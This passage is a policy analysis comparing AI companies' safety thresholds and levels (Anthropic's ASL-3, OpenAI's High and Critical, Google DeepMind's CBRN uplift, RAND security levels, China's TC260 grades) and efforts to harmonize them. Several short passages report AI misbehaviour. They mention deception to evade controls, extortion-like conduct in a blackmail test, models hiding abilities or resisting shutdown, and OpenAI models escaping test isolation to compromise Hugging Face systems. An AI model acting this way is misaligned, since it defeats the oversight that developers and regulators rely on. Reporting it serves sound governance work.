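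That reply doesn't settle much, because ASL-3 can mean either a kind of model or a set of safeguards. Nobody knew whether Anthropic had reached ASL-3 in the first sense, because nobody knew whether Claude Opus 4 had the dangerous ability. In the second sense, Anthropic had plainly reached it that day and would have had to fulfill its old promise by then. The better defense was that the company had already withdrawn the promise in its March 2025 changelog.

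### What policymakers picked up

California was the obvious place for the activation to influence policy. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, less than four weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4.

The report did mention the launch. According to Slashdot's *California AI policy report warns of irreversible harms*, the experts pointed to the Claude 4 models when they discussed how quickly AI had advanced since the veto and how the advances might help people carry out cyberattacks or acquire chemical and biological weapons. The experts also wrote that evidence of these weapons risks had grown since their March draft and that developers were reporting "capability jumps", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect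 from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*.

The phrase "capability jumps" describes what models can do, so on this point the experts were closer to Axios than to TIME. The evidence also supported them, since Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, whether or not it had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

The experts' recommendations don't require anyone to know what ASL-3 means. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes in its executive summary a "trust but verify" approach, with published safety information, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" for deciding which companies a policy should cover, and gives as examples the computing power used to train a model and the number of people who use it. A government can set both thresholds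 itself, without relying on a company's judgment of how dangerous its model is.

California's legislators were by then working on a narrower bill, SB 53, which would make large developers publish their safety protocols. In a July staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring developers to include "capability thresholds" in their protocols, disclose when a model exceeds one, and document their response. The safety levels rest on the same if-then idea, but the committee used a general term that any company could apply to its own framework.

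The analysis left Claude Opus 4 out of two passages where it would have fitted well. The staff used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Anthropic's example of a modern frontier model, although Claude Opus 4 had been out for almost two months. In the paragraph on biological weapons, they relied on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Anthropic's announcement that it could no longer rule out Claude Opus 4 giving serious help with such weapons was more recent and arguably stronger evidence.

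The bill dealt more directly with the kind of behavior that had made headlines. Its list of dangerous capabilities included engaging, with little human involvement, in conduct that would be extortion if a person did it. The bill would also have required developers to report a model that used deception to get around their controls, except in a test designed to bring out that behavior. The analysis doesn't connect either provision to Claude Opus 4, and nothing else suggests that the blackmail test inspired them.

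Outside California, it is hard to find any policymaker who took up the label in the weeks after the activation. No legislator seems to have attracted notice by using the term "ASL-3" in a hearing to make a point about the launch, or by making a public statement about it. No government evaluator appears to have published its own judgment on whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had said that its work with outside experts and government partners would help validate its security measures, but that was a promise to cooperate rather than a public verdict from those partners.

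There is little public evidence that governments recognized the first use of ASL-3 as a signal and acted on it together in 2025, as Anthropic may have hoped. Officials may have discussed the activation in private. Official documents did include reports that models were getting better at dangerous tasks, and the general idea of a capability threshold.

### What the public understands

No published survey appears to ask people whether they recognize the term "ASL-3" or what they think it means. News articles are a poor substitute because they show what journalists understood, and readers may have understood something else or skipped the paragraph that mentioned it. People who learned of Claude Opus 4 only from the BBC's article would not have seen the term.

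Existing surveys measure attitudes to AI in general. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 31% said they were worried about generative AI and 27% said they were optimistic. The Center for AI Safety mentions an Axios poll from around the time of the launch, in which 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down. People can hold any of these views without having heard of AI safety levels. The results suggest that many people would be interested in a clear signal about a model's dangers, but they don't show whether people would understand ASL-3.

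A useful survey would use the label itself, which J.D. Power's survey about self-driving cars did not do. Researchers could tell one group that a company had released a model "under the ASL-3 Standard", and tell another in plain words that the company had added protections against weapons misuse as a precaution. They could then ask both groups whether the model was more dangerous than the previous one, whether it was better protected, and whether the company knew the model could help someone build a weapon. If the first group answered less accurately, the plain wording would be the better way to inform the public, and the label would be worth keeping only if it was useful to specialists.

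## Can levels be compared across companies?

Since Anthropic published the first safety framework, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. Most use their own terms. Outsiders would like to know whether "ASL-3" at Anthropic means about the same as "High" at OpenAI, and the companies need to know too, because some of their promises depend on each other's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' overall risk reduction in some circumstances, but only "as far as we can tell". These comparisons would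 be much easier if a label meant the same thing at both companies.

A table matching different companies' levels is easiest to build for a single risk. A good choice is the risk that a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold close to it.

### Three thresholds for one danger

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's relevant critical capability level is "CBRN uplift 1", where "uplift" means the extra help a model gives someone.

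| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | High capability, biological and chemical | CBRN uplift 1 |
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Gives them meaningful help to create a known threat | Gives them help that adds to the expected harm |
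| Compared with what | No stated baseline | Tools available in 2021 | The company's reference scenarios |
| How severe the harm | Potentially catastrophic, with no figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe, with no figure in the threshold |
| What the company then requires | ASL-3 protections or better | Security and misuse safeguards that meet its "High standard" | Security at about RAND's SL2, and a written case for safety before general release |

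OpenAI may soon change its wording. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, said the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. But OpenAI still used "High" and "Critical" when it released GPT-6.2 in November.

The three thresholds are similar enough for a rough translation between them. Each is the lowest biological threshold in its framework and concerns people who would struggle to make a biological weapon by themselves.

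Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds have also become more similar. OpenAI's High threshold covers known threats, and its higher threshold, Critical, includes new ones. Anthropic made a similar distinction in February 2026 when it divided its weapons threshold into "non-novel" and "novel". In the same revision, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had already moved them to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

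The companies have openly borrowed from each other, though they have shared procedures more readily than names for levels. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

### Who gets the help, and with what

A physics graduate with no training in biology has a STEM degree and so seems to count under Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's threshold requires a "relevant" background, which might exclude the same person. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to resources, so it could include a moderately funded group that has hired a biologist with a PhD. A model might greatly help that group but be of little use to the physics graduate.

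The companies also describe different tasks. Anthropic's threshold includes using the weapon, whereas OpenAI's requires only creating the threat. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it might be rated High by OpenAI but fall below Anthropic's threshold. However, OpenAI's tests do cover release, as the last of five stages that begin with choosing an idea.

When OpenAI assesses whether a model is "High in biological and chemical", it gives priority to biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A High rating therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI tested the model's chemistry as thoroughly as its biology.

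### Better than what?

The choice of baseline can matter more than the wording. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing some difficult step with the tools of 2021, 16% with the best AI of 2023, and 25% with a new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points over the first baseline and 9 over the second. If a rival's current model already gives the novice a 24% chance, the new model adds only one point to what people can get elsewhere.

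OpenAI's threshold uses the first comparison. This keeps the threshold from rising each time somebody releases a better model, and it makes a High rating easier to interpret years later. Anthropic's table gives a date only for the higher of its two thresholds, where the suggested comparison is with a world that has nothing better than the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI does consider rival models later, when its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The group considers which dangerous models other companies have released and how well those companies protect them. OpenAI could therefore make different decisions about two High models with the same abilities and safeguards if it assessed them a year apart.

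Severity is just as hard to match. OpenAI's figures for severe harm are close to those Anthropic gave in 2023 for a catastrophe. But Anthropic's current policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no number. Taken literally, that threshold is much higher than thousands of deaths. Anthropic probably doesn't apply it literally, since a biological attack by a few people with undergraduate degrees would rarely threaten humanity's existence. But outsiders can't tell from the text how severe a harm must be to count.

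### What the label is attached to

OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while "ASL-3" now describes Anthropic's safeguards, so a table that puts them in the same row compares a capability with a set of protections. "High" corresponds to Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, and "ASL-3 protections" correspond to OpenAI's "High standard" for safeguards. People rarely make this distinction in conversation, and it is easy to miss because OpenAI uses "High" for both the capability and the standard.

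OpenAI tests for the "High" threshold using a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so changes in how well a model refuses can't change its rating. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means the rating doesn't measure how well OpenAI has protected a particular model.

A label's position on its scale can also mislead people. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they had played no practical part in its decisions, so High is now the lower of two levels. Yet in June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier". It also wrote that these models might enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents, although OpenAI's threshold assumes a basic technical background.

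Meta and OpenAI have used "high" to mean different things. In the framework Meta published in February 2025, a model was "high" risk if it gave significant help toward a catastrophic attack without making the attack possible. Meta's policy was not to release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate". OpenAI sells models it rates High to the public, with safeguards. A legislator who assumed the word meant the same at both companies would conclude that OpenAI was selling the kind of model Meta had promised not to release.

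In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, set a target for its deployed system to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. This measures the system with its safeguards working, so xAI could meet the target with a very dangerous model and an excellent filter. The target has the advantage of being a number, but it can't be converted into "High" or "ASL-3".

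### What each company announced

| Date | Company and model | What the company reported about biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | It could not clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold |
| June 2025 | OpenAI, future models | It expected upcoming models to reach High |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | It would treat the launch as High, without definitive evidence |
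| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model had reached an early-warning level for CBRN uplift 1 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | It would treat the reasoning version as High |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Both models were High |

The three companies first made such announcements about a released model within about three months of each other. That timing is some of the best evidence that their thresholds roughly correspond, although the companies may also have been watching each other.

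None of these companies announced in 2025 that it had proved its model could help an amateur build a weapon. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is almost as explicit about this as Anthropic was in May. It states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose "a precautionary approach". OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

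Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced that Deep Think had reached an early-warning level. The company deliberately sets these levels below the critical capability level so that it has time to prepare before a model gets there. Reaching an early-warning level doesn't mean that a model has reached the critical capability level, or even that the company can't rule that out. A headline saying that all three companies had "reached" their biological thresholds by August 2025 would have been wrong about each of them.

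The rules for deciding whether a model has reached a level also differ. OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model isn't High. If the results are inconclusive, the group can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts, and then judges all the evidence together. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required the safeguards by default after the same inconclusive results, while OpenAI's would have left the decision to the group.

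In another domain, cybersecurity, OpenAI has distinguished between being unable to rule out that a model has reached a level and concluding that it has. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, met the threshold. Readers of both documents could tell that the company had become more certain.

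The biological rating is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models were High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity. Readers can't tell from "High" whether OpenAI has since found the evidence it lacked in July 2025. Adding "confirmed" or "precautionary" to the label would solve this.

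A company's failure to declare a level is even harder to interpret. GovAI reports Anthropic's own argument that its old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. The same incentive exists wherever a declaration triggers burdensome requirements. If one developer announces that its model has reached a dangerous level and another doesn't, the second may have a weaker model, or it may just be slower to admit what its model can do.

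### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

A government office that compared Claude Opus 4 with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 would have found them in much the same position. Both companies were unsure whether their product could help a novice make a biological weapon, and both had added safeguards in case it could. The office might have treated Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's High as equivalent without looking further.

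On paper, Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), while OpenAI's High threshold covered only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also trained its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear and radiological weapons, but this was part of its ordinary safety work, so the High label didn't show how well that training worked.

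The office also learned different things about theft from the two labels. Anthropic had published a list of which attackers its security was meant to stop and which it wasn't. OpenAI's thresholds called for security controls at the High standard without specifying which attackers they should stop. The office could have criticized Anthropic's list, as others did, but OpenAI's thresholds contained no equivalent to criticize. The lack of a list doesn't show that OpenAI's security was worse.

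Nor did the companies define "good enough" in the same way. Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. OpenAI's safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its framework lists several ways to argue that they do:

- The model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitors catch malicious users before they can do an unacceptable amount of harm.
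- The people who have access can be trusted.

OpenAI describes its more detailed examples of safeguards as illustrations rather than a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, approved of the general direction but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The same complaint would apply to much of Anthropic's policy since October 2024.

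Because of the argument about trusted users, two models with the same rating could have very different protections. One High model might refuse dangerous biology questions from everyone, while another might answer them for a small group of vetted scientists. OpenAI already restricts access to some models this way. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards. This may be safe if the vetting is good, but someone who knows only the rating can't tell which kind of protection a model has.

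### One rating, changing safeguards

Protections can differ even between versions of a single model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, all built on the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards, one had the separate classifiers switched off, and others had the full set of safeguards that customers would get.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the model with the classifiers off, so that it had to rely on its own training to refuse. An early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them all along.

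Customers were probably never exposed to this weakness, because the classifiers would have been running. But one of the model's layers of defense was nearly missing on this test and then returned within about three weeks, and the model's High rating would not have changed. SecureBio also found no distinct step change in biological capabilities from earlier models. Its report was informative because SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, and a capability rating can't measure them.

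### The gap widens higher up

The companies' higher thresholds differ more than their lower ones. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or be connected to laboratory tools and complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

A fully automated laboratory that reproduced a known, regulated pathogen would meet OpenAI's second condition, but it wouldn't obviously meet Anthropic's higher threshold, which is about new weapons. A model that replaced a rare specialist for a team of recent PhDs would meet that threshold, but OpenAI's first condition refers to helping an expert, and it isn't clear whether such a team counts.

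The companies' plans for these levels differ more. Anthropic would extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, but its strictness in practice depends on what counts as a specification, which OpenAI can decide for itself.

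OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, so OpenAI is at least trying to tell the two levels apart. A mapping between companies' levels that works tolerably for today's models may be of little use for the models that worry people most.

### What outside comparisons use instead

Researchers who compare safety frameworks mostly ignore the names of the levels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed the published policies of 12 companies in the December 2025 edition of its Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies. It grouped passages by subject, such as capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the conditions for halting development, so readers can compare Anthropic's text with OpenAI's without first deciding whether "ASL-3" equals "High". METR didn't grade the policies. As the table above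 shows, two companies can both have a threshold for biological weapons but mean different things by it.

In a paper from late 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already present in at least one of the frameworks would have scored 52%.

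These percentages depend on the choice of criteria, and a framework can score badly because it leaves out things the company does in practice. Still, one of the most common gaps, the lack of a numerical limit on how much risk the company would tolerate, directly affects the crosswalk. If Anthropic and OpenAI each published the highest probability of a catastrophe they would accept, outsiders could compare the two figures even if the thresholds had nothing else in common.

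The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades the companies themselves. For the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts assessed eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-.

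A letter grade is easier to understand than any of the companies' own labels, and the same panel grades every company. But the grade covers too many subjects to stand in for a safety level. Anthropic and OpenAI's matching C+ grades don't mean that they protect their models equally well against someone trying to make a biological weapon, since a company can make up for weak safeguards with good governance.

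## What has been done to agree on common terms?

A government office comparing Claude Opus 4 with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 had to work out for itself how "ASL-3" compared with "High". Governments, companies and standards bodies have all tried to make such comparisons easier. Some of their efforts concern the words in a safety framework, while others concern the thresholds, the evidence that a model has reached one, or the safeguards that should follow. Agreement on one of these doesn't bring agreement on the rest. For example, two companies could run the same test and still disagree about which score is dangerous.

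### Seoul and the promise to have thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI were among them, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

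The signatories agreed to have thresholds but did not agree on any particular one. Each company could base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. OpenAI's "High" describes a model without its safeguards, while xAI's target for how rarely Grok answers restricted questions describes a system with them, and both qualify.

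This did spread the general format of a safety framework. The 12 companies in METR's survey were all signatories.

At the summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and develop proposals before the Paris summit. That summit ended without any agreed thresholds.

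### Words for tests, and tests in common

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has worked mostly on terminology and methods. In 2025 it published technical reports on how companies assess dangerous capabilities, define risks and thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. In an earlier paper, it distinguished several kinds of safety test, including question sets, red-teaming, and uplift studies, in which researchers measure how much better people do a task with a model's help.

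Distinctions like these are useful because "tested for biological risk" can mean an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or a laboratory trial lasting several months. But the Forum mainly describes good practice and can't require its members to follow it. The members are the obvious users of its reports, yet none has given up its own level names for a common set.

Government institutes have concentrated on evidence from tests. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the first joint tests, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later rounds covered AI agents, including how well they resisted leaking sensitive information. The testers found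 that apparently small choices, such as a model's settings or how they judged its answers, could affect the results.

That finding matters for any crosswalk between companies. Three cooperating institutes had to work to get comparable results from one model, so two competing companies with different models and tests are unlikely to get them without deliberate effort. The institutes are the main users of this work so far, and they haven't agreed on a score at which a developer should add safeguards.

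Even the institutes' names have changed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the network later dropped "safety" from its name. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the American institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. China was not among the network's founders. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to these institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

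Standards bodies have produced general vocabulary and management rules. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning". It predates the first safety framework. Their ISO/IEC 42001 standard sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A customer can infer from it that Anthropic has procedures for managing AI, but not what its models can do or which attackers its safeguards would stop.

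### The RAND security levels

The most successful shared scale covers only one part of the problem, the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five groups by the number of people, time and money they could commit to one operation, and defines a security level for each group.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
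|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them |
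| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommended measures for each level. The more urgent ones included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up programs against insider threats. SL5 would require much more, including completely isolated networks for work with the weights. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

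Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cites RAND's SL scale directly. It recommends about SL2 for a model that reaches its first threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two of the policy's four thresholds, those for novel chemical or biological weapons and for the automation of research. Earlier versions had an ASL-4 Security Standard for the most comparable thresholds.

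The scale allows some comparisons that the companies' own labels, such as "ASL-3" and "CBRN uplift 1", don't. The "opportunistic theft" that Anthropic wants developers to guard against at its lower weapons threshold sounds close to what SL2 covers, and Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for its similar threshold. The two companies therefore seem to agree fairly well about the minimum for the industry.

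Equating Anthropic's ASL-3 with RAND's SL3 because they share a number would be a mistake, though. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a reader who did this in late May 2025 would have expected protection against employees whom Anthropic had just excluded from the threats its standard covers.

Under RAND's definitions, Anthropic's recommendation for models that automate research also has a gap. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should be able to argue that stealing its weights won't help attackers cause a catastrophe, even if they are backed by "top-tier states". SL4 is meant to stop those states' standard operations, but a model this powerful would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Stopping that would require SL5, which RAND thought nobody could yet achieve.

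Anthropic partly deals with this by making the requirement conditional. It wants security calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and says that developers inside such a regime needn't treat each other as threats. If the most capable states joined, a lower level of security might be enough. This is reasonable as policy, but it makes "roughly SL4" an estimate that depends on international politics, and another developer could make a different one.

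### Why an outside scale may travel better

A developer can cite RAND's scale without using a competitor's terms. Google DeepMind probably wouldn't announce that Gemini had reached "ASL-3", but it can refer to SL2 without appearing to follow Anthropic. Using RAND's scale also makes it harder for a company to change the standard to suit itself. Anthropic could rewrite its definition of a sophisticated insider shortly before saying that it met its own standard, but it can't rewrite RAND's.

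RAND also chose an easier subject. People have been stealing secrets from computers for decades, so security specialists have a fair idea of what a criminal gang or an intelligence service can do. The levels describe attackers and don't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous a model is. An equally clear scale for biological misuse would be harder to write.

RAND wrote the shared scale but doesn't inspect data centers. Developers rate their own security, and a developer can decide for itself that it is "roughly" at a given level.

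*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, says there is "no common measuring stick" for AI and would have the US government create one. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would together set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires. They would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk.

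The proposal bases this scale on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, which grade how much harm a facility could do, and the CDC's biosafety levels, which grade containment. The agencies would have to distinguish hazards from safeguards to avoid repeating the confusion over ASL-3.

There is political demand for such a scale. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organizations wrote to the US Senate to ask for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", because they don't trust companies to write rules for their own products. The letter is evidence that these groups distrust company labels, however well Anthropic or OpenAI defines its terms, but it doesn't show that a government scale would be better designed. A US government scale may also be as hard for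 the Chinese government to adopt as Anthropic's scale is for OpenAI.

### How China grades risk

China already has a grading system from an official standards body. TC260, a committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the country's most influential AI standards body, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Grading first appeared in the second version a year earlier, as the European standards project SESEC reported in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The new version puts more emphasis on grading, according to China National Radio (2026).

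TC260 bases the grades mainly on where people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely they use it. Under the framework, which isn't binding, developers and others should then match their precautions to the grade. In an interview published by the news site Hangzhou.com.cn (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described the framework as a yardstick that regulators can measure a company against, and argued that following it would also earn a company its users' trust.

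In July 2026 TC260 released a more detailed scheme, a draft national standard with five levels, which China Briefing, a business publication, translates as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The level depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the strictest level for any part of the assessment applies to the whole application. National standards of this type are usually voluntary, but Chinese regulators often use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws.

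These grades could be matched to Western company terms only in part, because TC260 mainly grades applications and the companies mainly grade models. If a developer used one model for both a cooking assistant with a few thousand users and software that helps run a power grid, TC260's principles could give the two systems very different grades. Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend only on whether the model could help someone make a weapon, so the result would be the same for both systems. An application might also be graded "major" in China because millions of people rely on a mediocre model for medical advice. An American official who read "major" as "High" would wrongly conclude that the model had a dangerous ability.

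The closest match is probably Anthropic's threshold for "high-stakes sabotage", which gets less attention than the ones for weapons. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least moderate autonomy. Reliance and access are facts about how people use a system, so this threshold combines much the same considerations as TC260's. A specialist could plausibly map one to the other.

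The European Union's AI Act is another candidate. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that the act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as TC260's draft does. But China Briefing warns companies not to assume the two are equivalent. The Chinese draft includes harms to people's thinking and to ethics, and companies in China must also follow content rules that have no close European counterpart.

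Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". TC260 translates it as "safety" in the English title of its framework, while China Briefing translates it as "security" in the title of the draft standard. In English, people often use "safety" for harm that an AI system does and "security" for protection against attackers, so the choice of word can change what a reader expects.

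It may be easier to agree on what the dangers are. TC260's framework describes models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse to shut down, and it mentions a case in which a model broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. Anthropic and OpenAI worry about the same behavior. TC260 also proposes coordinating rules and technical standards internationally and studying common principles for catastrophic risks. It published the framework with a full English version, evidently for foreign readers.

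Chinese researchers Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Strategic Study of CAE*, also found that existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of language models were fragmented. They proposed a new scheme with three levels and a standard "risk label card" for each case.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want to harmonize

Both companies have called for more harmonization, but neither has asked the world to adopt a common set of level names.

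In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says that if national regulators start judging developers' safety arguments, it wants countries to try to harmonize their rules, including their "standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom. Otherwise, a developer could take a weak argument to whichever country would accept it. Until regulators take on that role, standards bodies or auditors could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

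OpenAI focuses on disclosure and oversight. In October 2026, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability" and for stronger public institutions to test models before release. It also wants stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. OpenAI cited an incident in which its own models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

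With OpenAI's proposal, a regulator could expect every large developer to publish the same kinds of information, but one company's evidence might still be much weaker than another's. Anthropic's proposal would address the quality of the evidence, which is more ambitious and requires someone with the authority to reject a bad argument. Either would probably help outsiders more than a rule that every company must use the same level names, such as "level 3".

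Both companies also have an interest in the outcome. A single set of requirements is cheaper to follow than many, and a company that helps write the requirements can steer them toward its existing practices. That is a reason for someone else to write them, though not a reason to reject the companies' proposals.

### The case against agreeing early

The best argument for waiting is that Anthropic couldn't tell from its own tests whether its models had passed some of its thresholds. An international committee that adopted the same thresholds would face the same uncertainty, and more people would be involved in resolving it.

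Early agreement could also preserve a mistake, such as the self-replication threshold for ASL-3 that Anthropic dropped in October 2024. If 16 companies and 27 governments had written that threshold into their rules in Seoul, they would have had to negotiate its removal, whereas Anthropic only had to revise its own document. Meanwhile, developers would have spent effort on the wrong danger, and anyone who proposed a change would have seemed to want weaker rules.

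A third worry is that negotiators will settle on requirements everyone can already meet. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the levels. A committee of competing companies would face the same temptation, and each member could blame the others for the result.

Waiting also makes switching more expensive, because each company is building tests, documents and staff training around its own terms. OpenAI argues for agreeing on some safeguards now and strengthening them as people learn more, rather than holding out for perfect ones. This would work only if the rules were easy to revise. Dated editions, like those of the SAE standard for driving automation, would help because everyone could see which version a company was using.

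### Sharing words before thresholds

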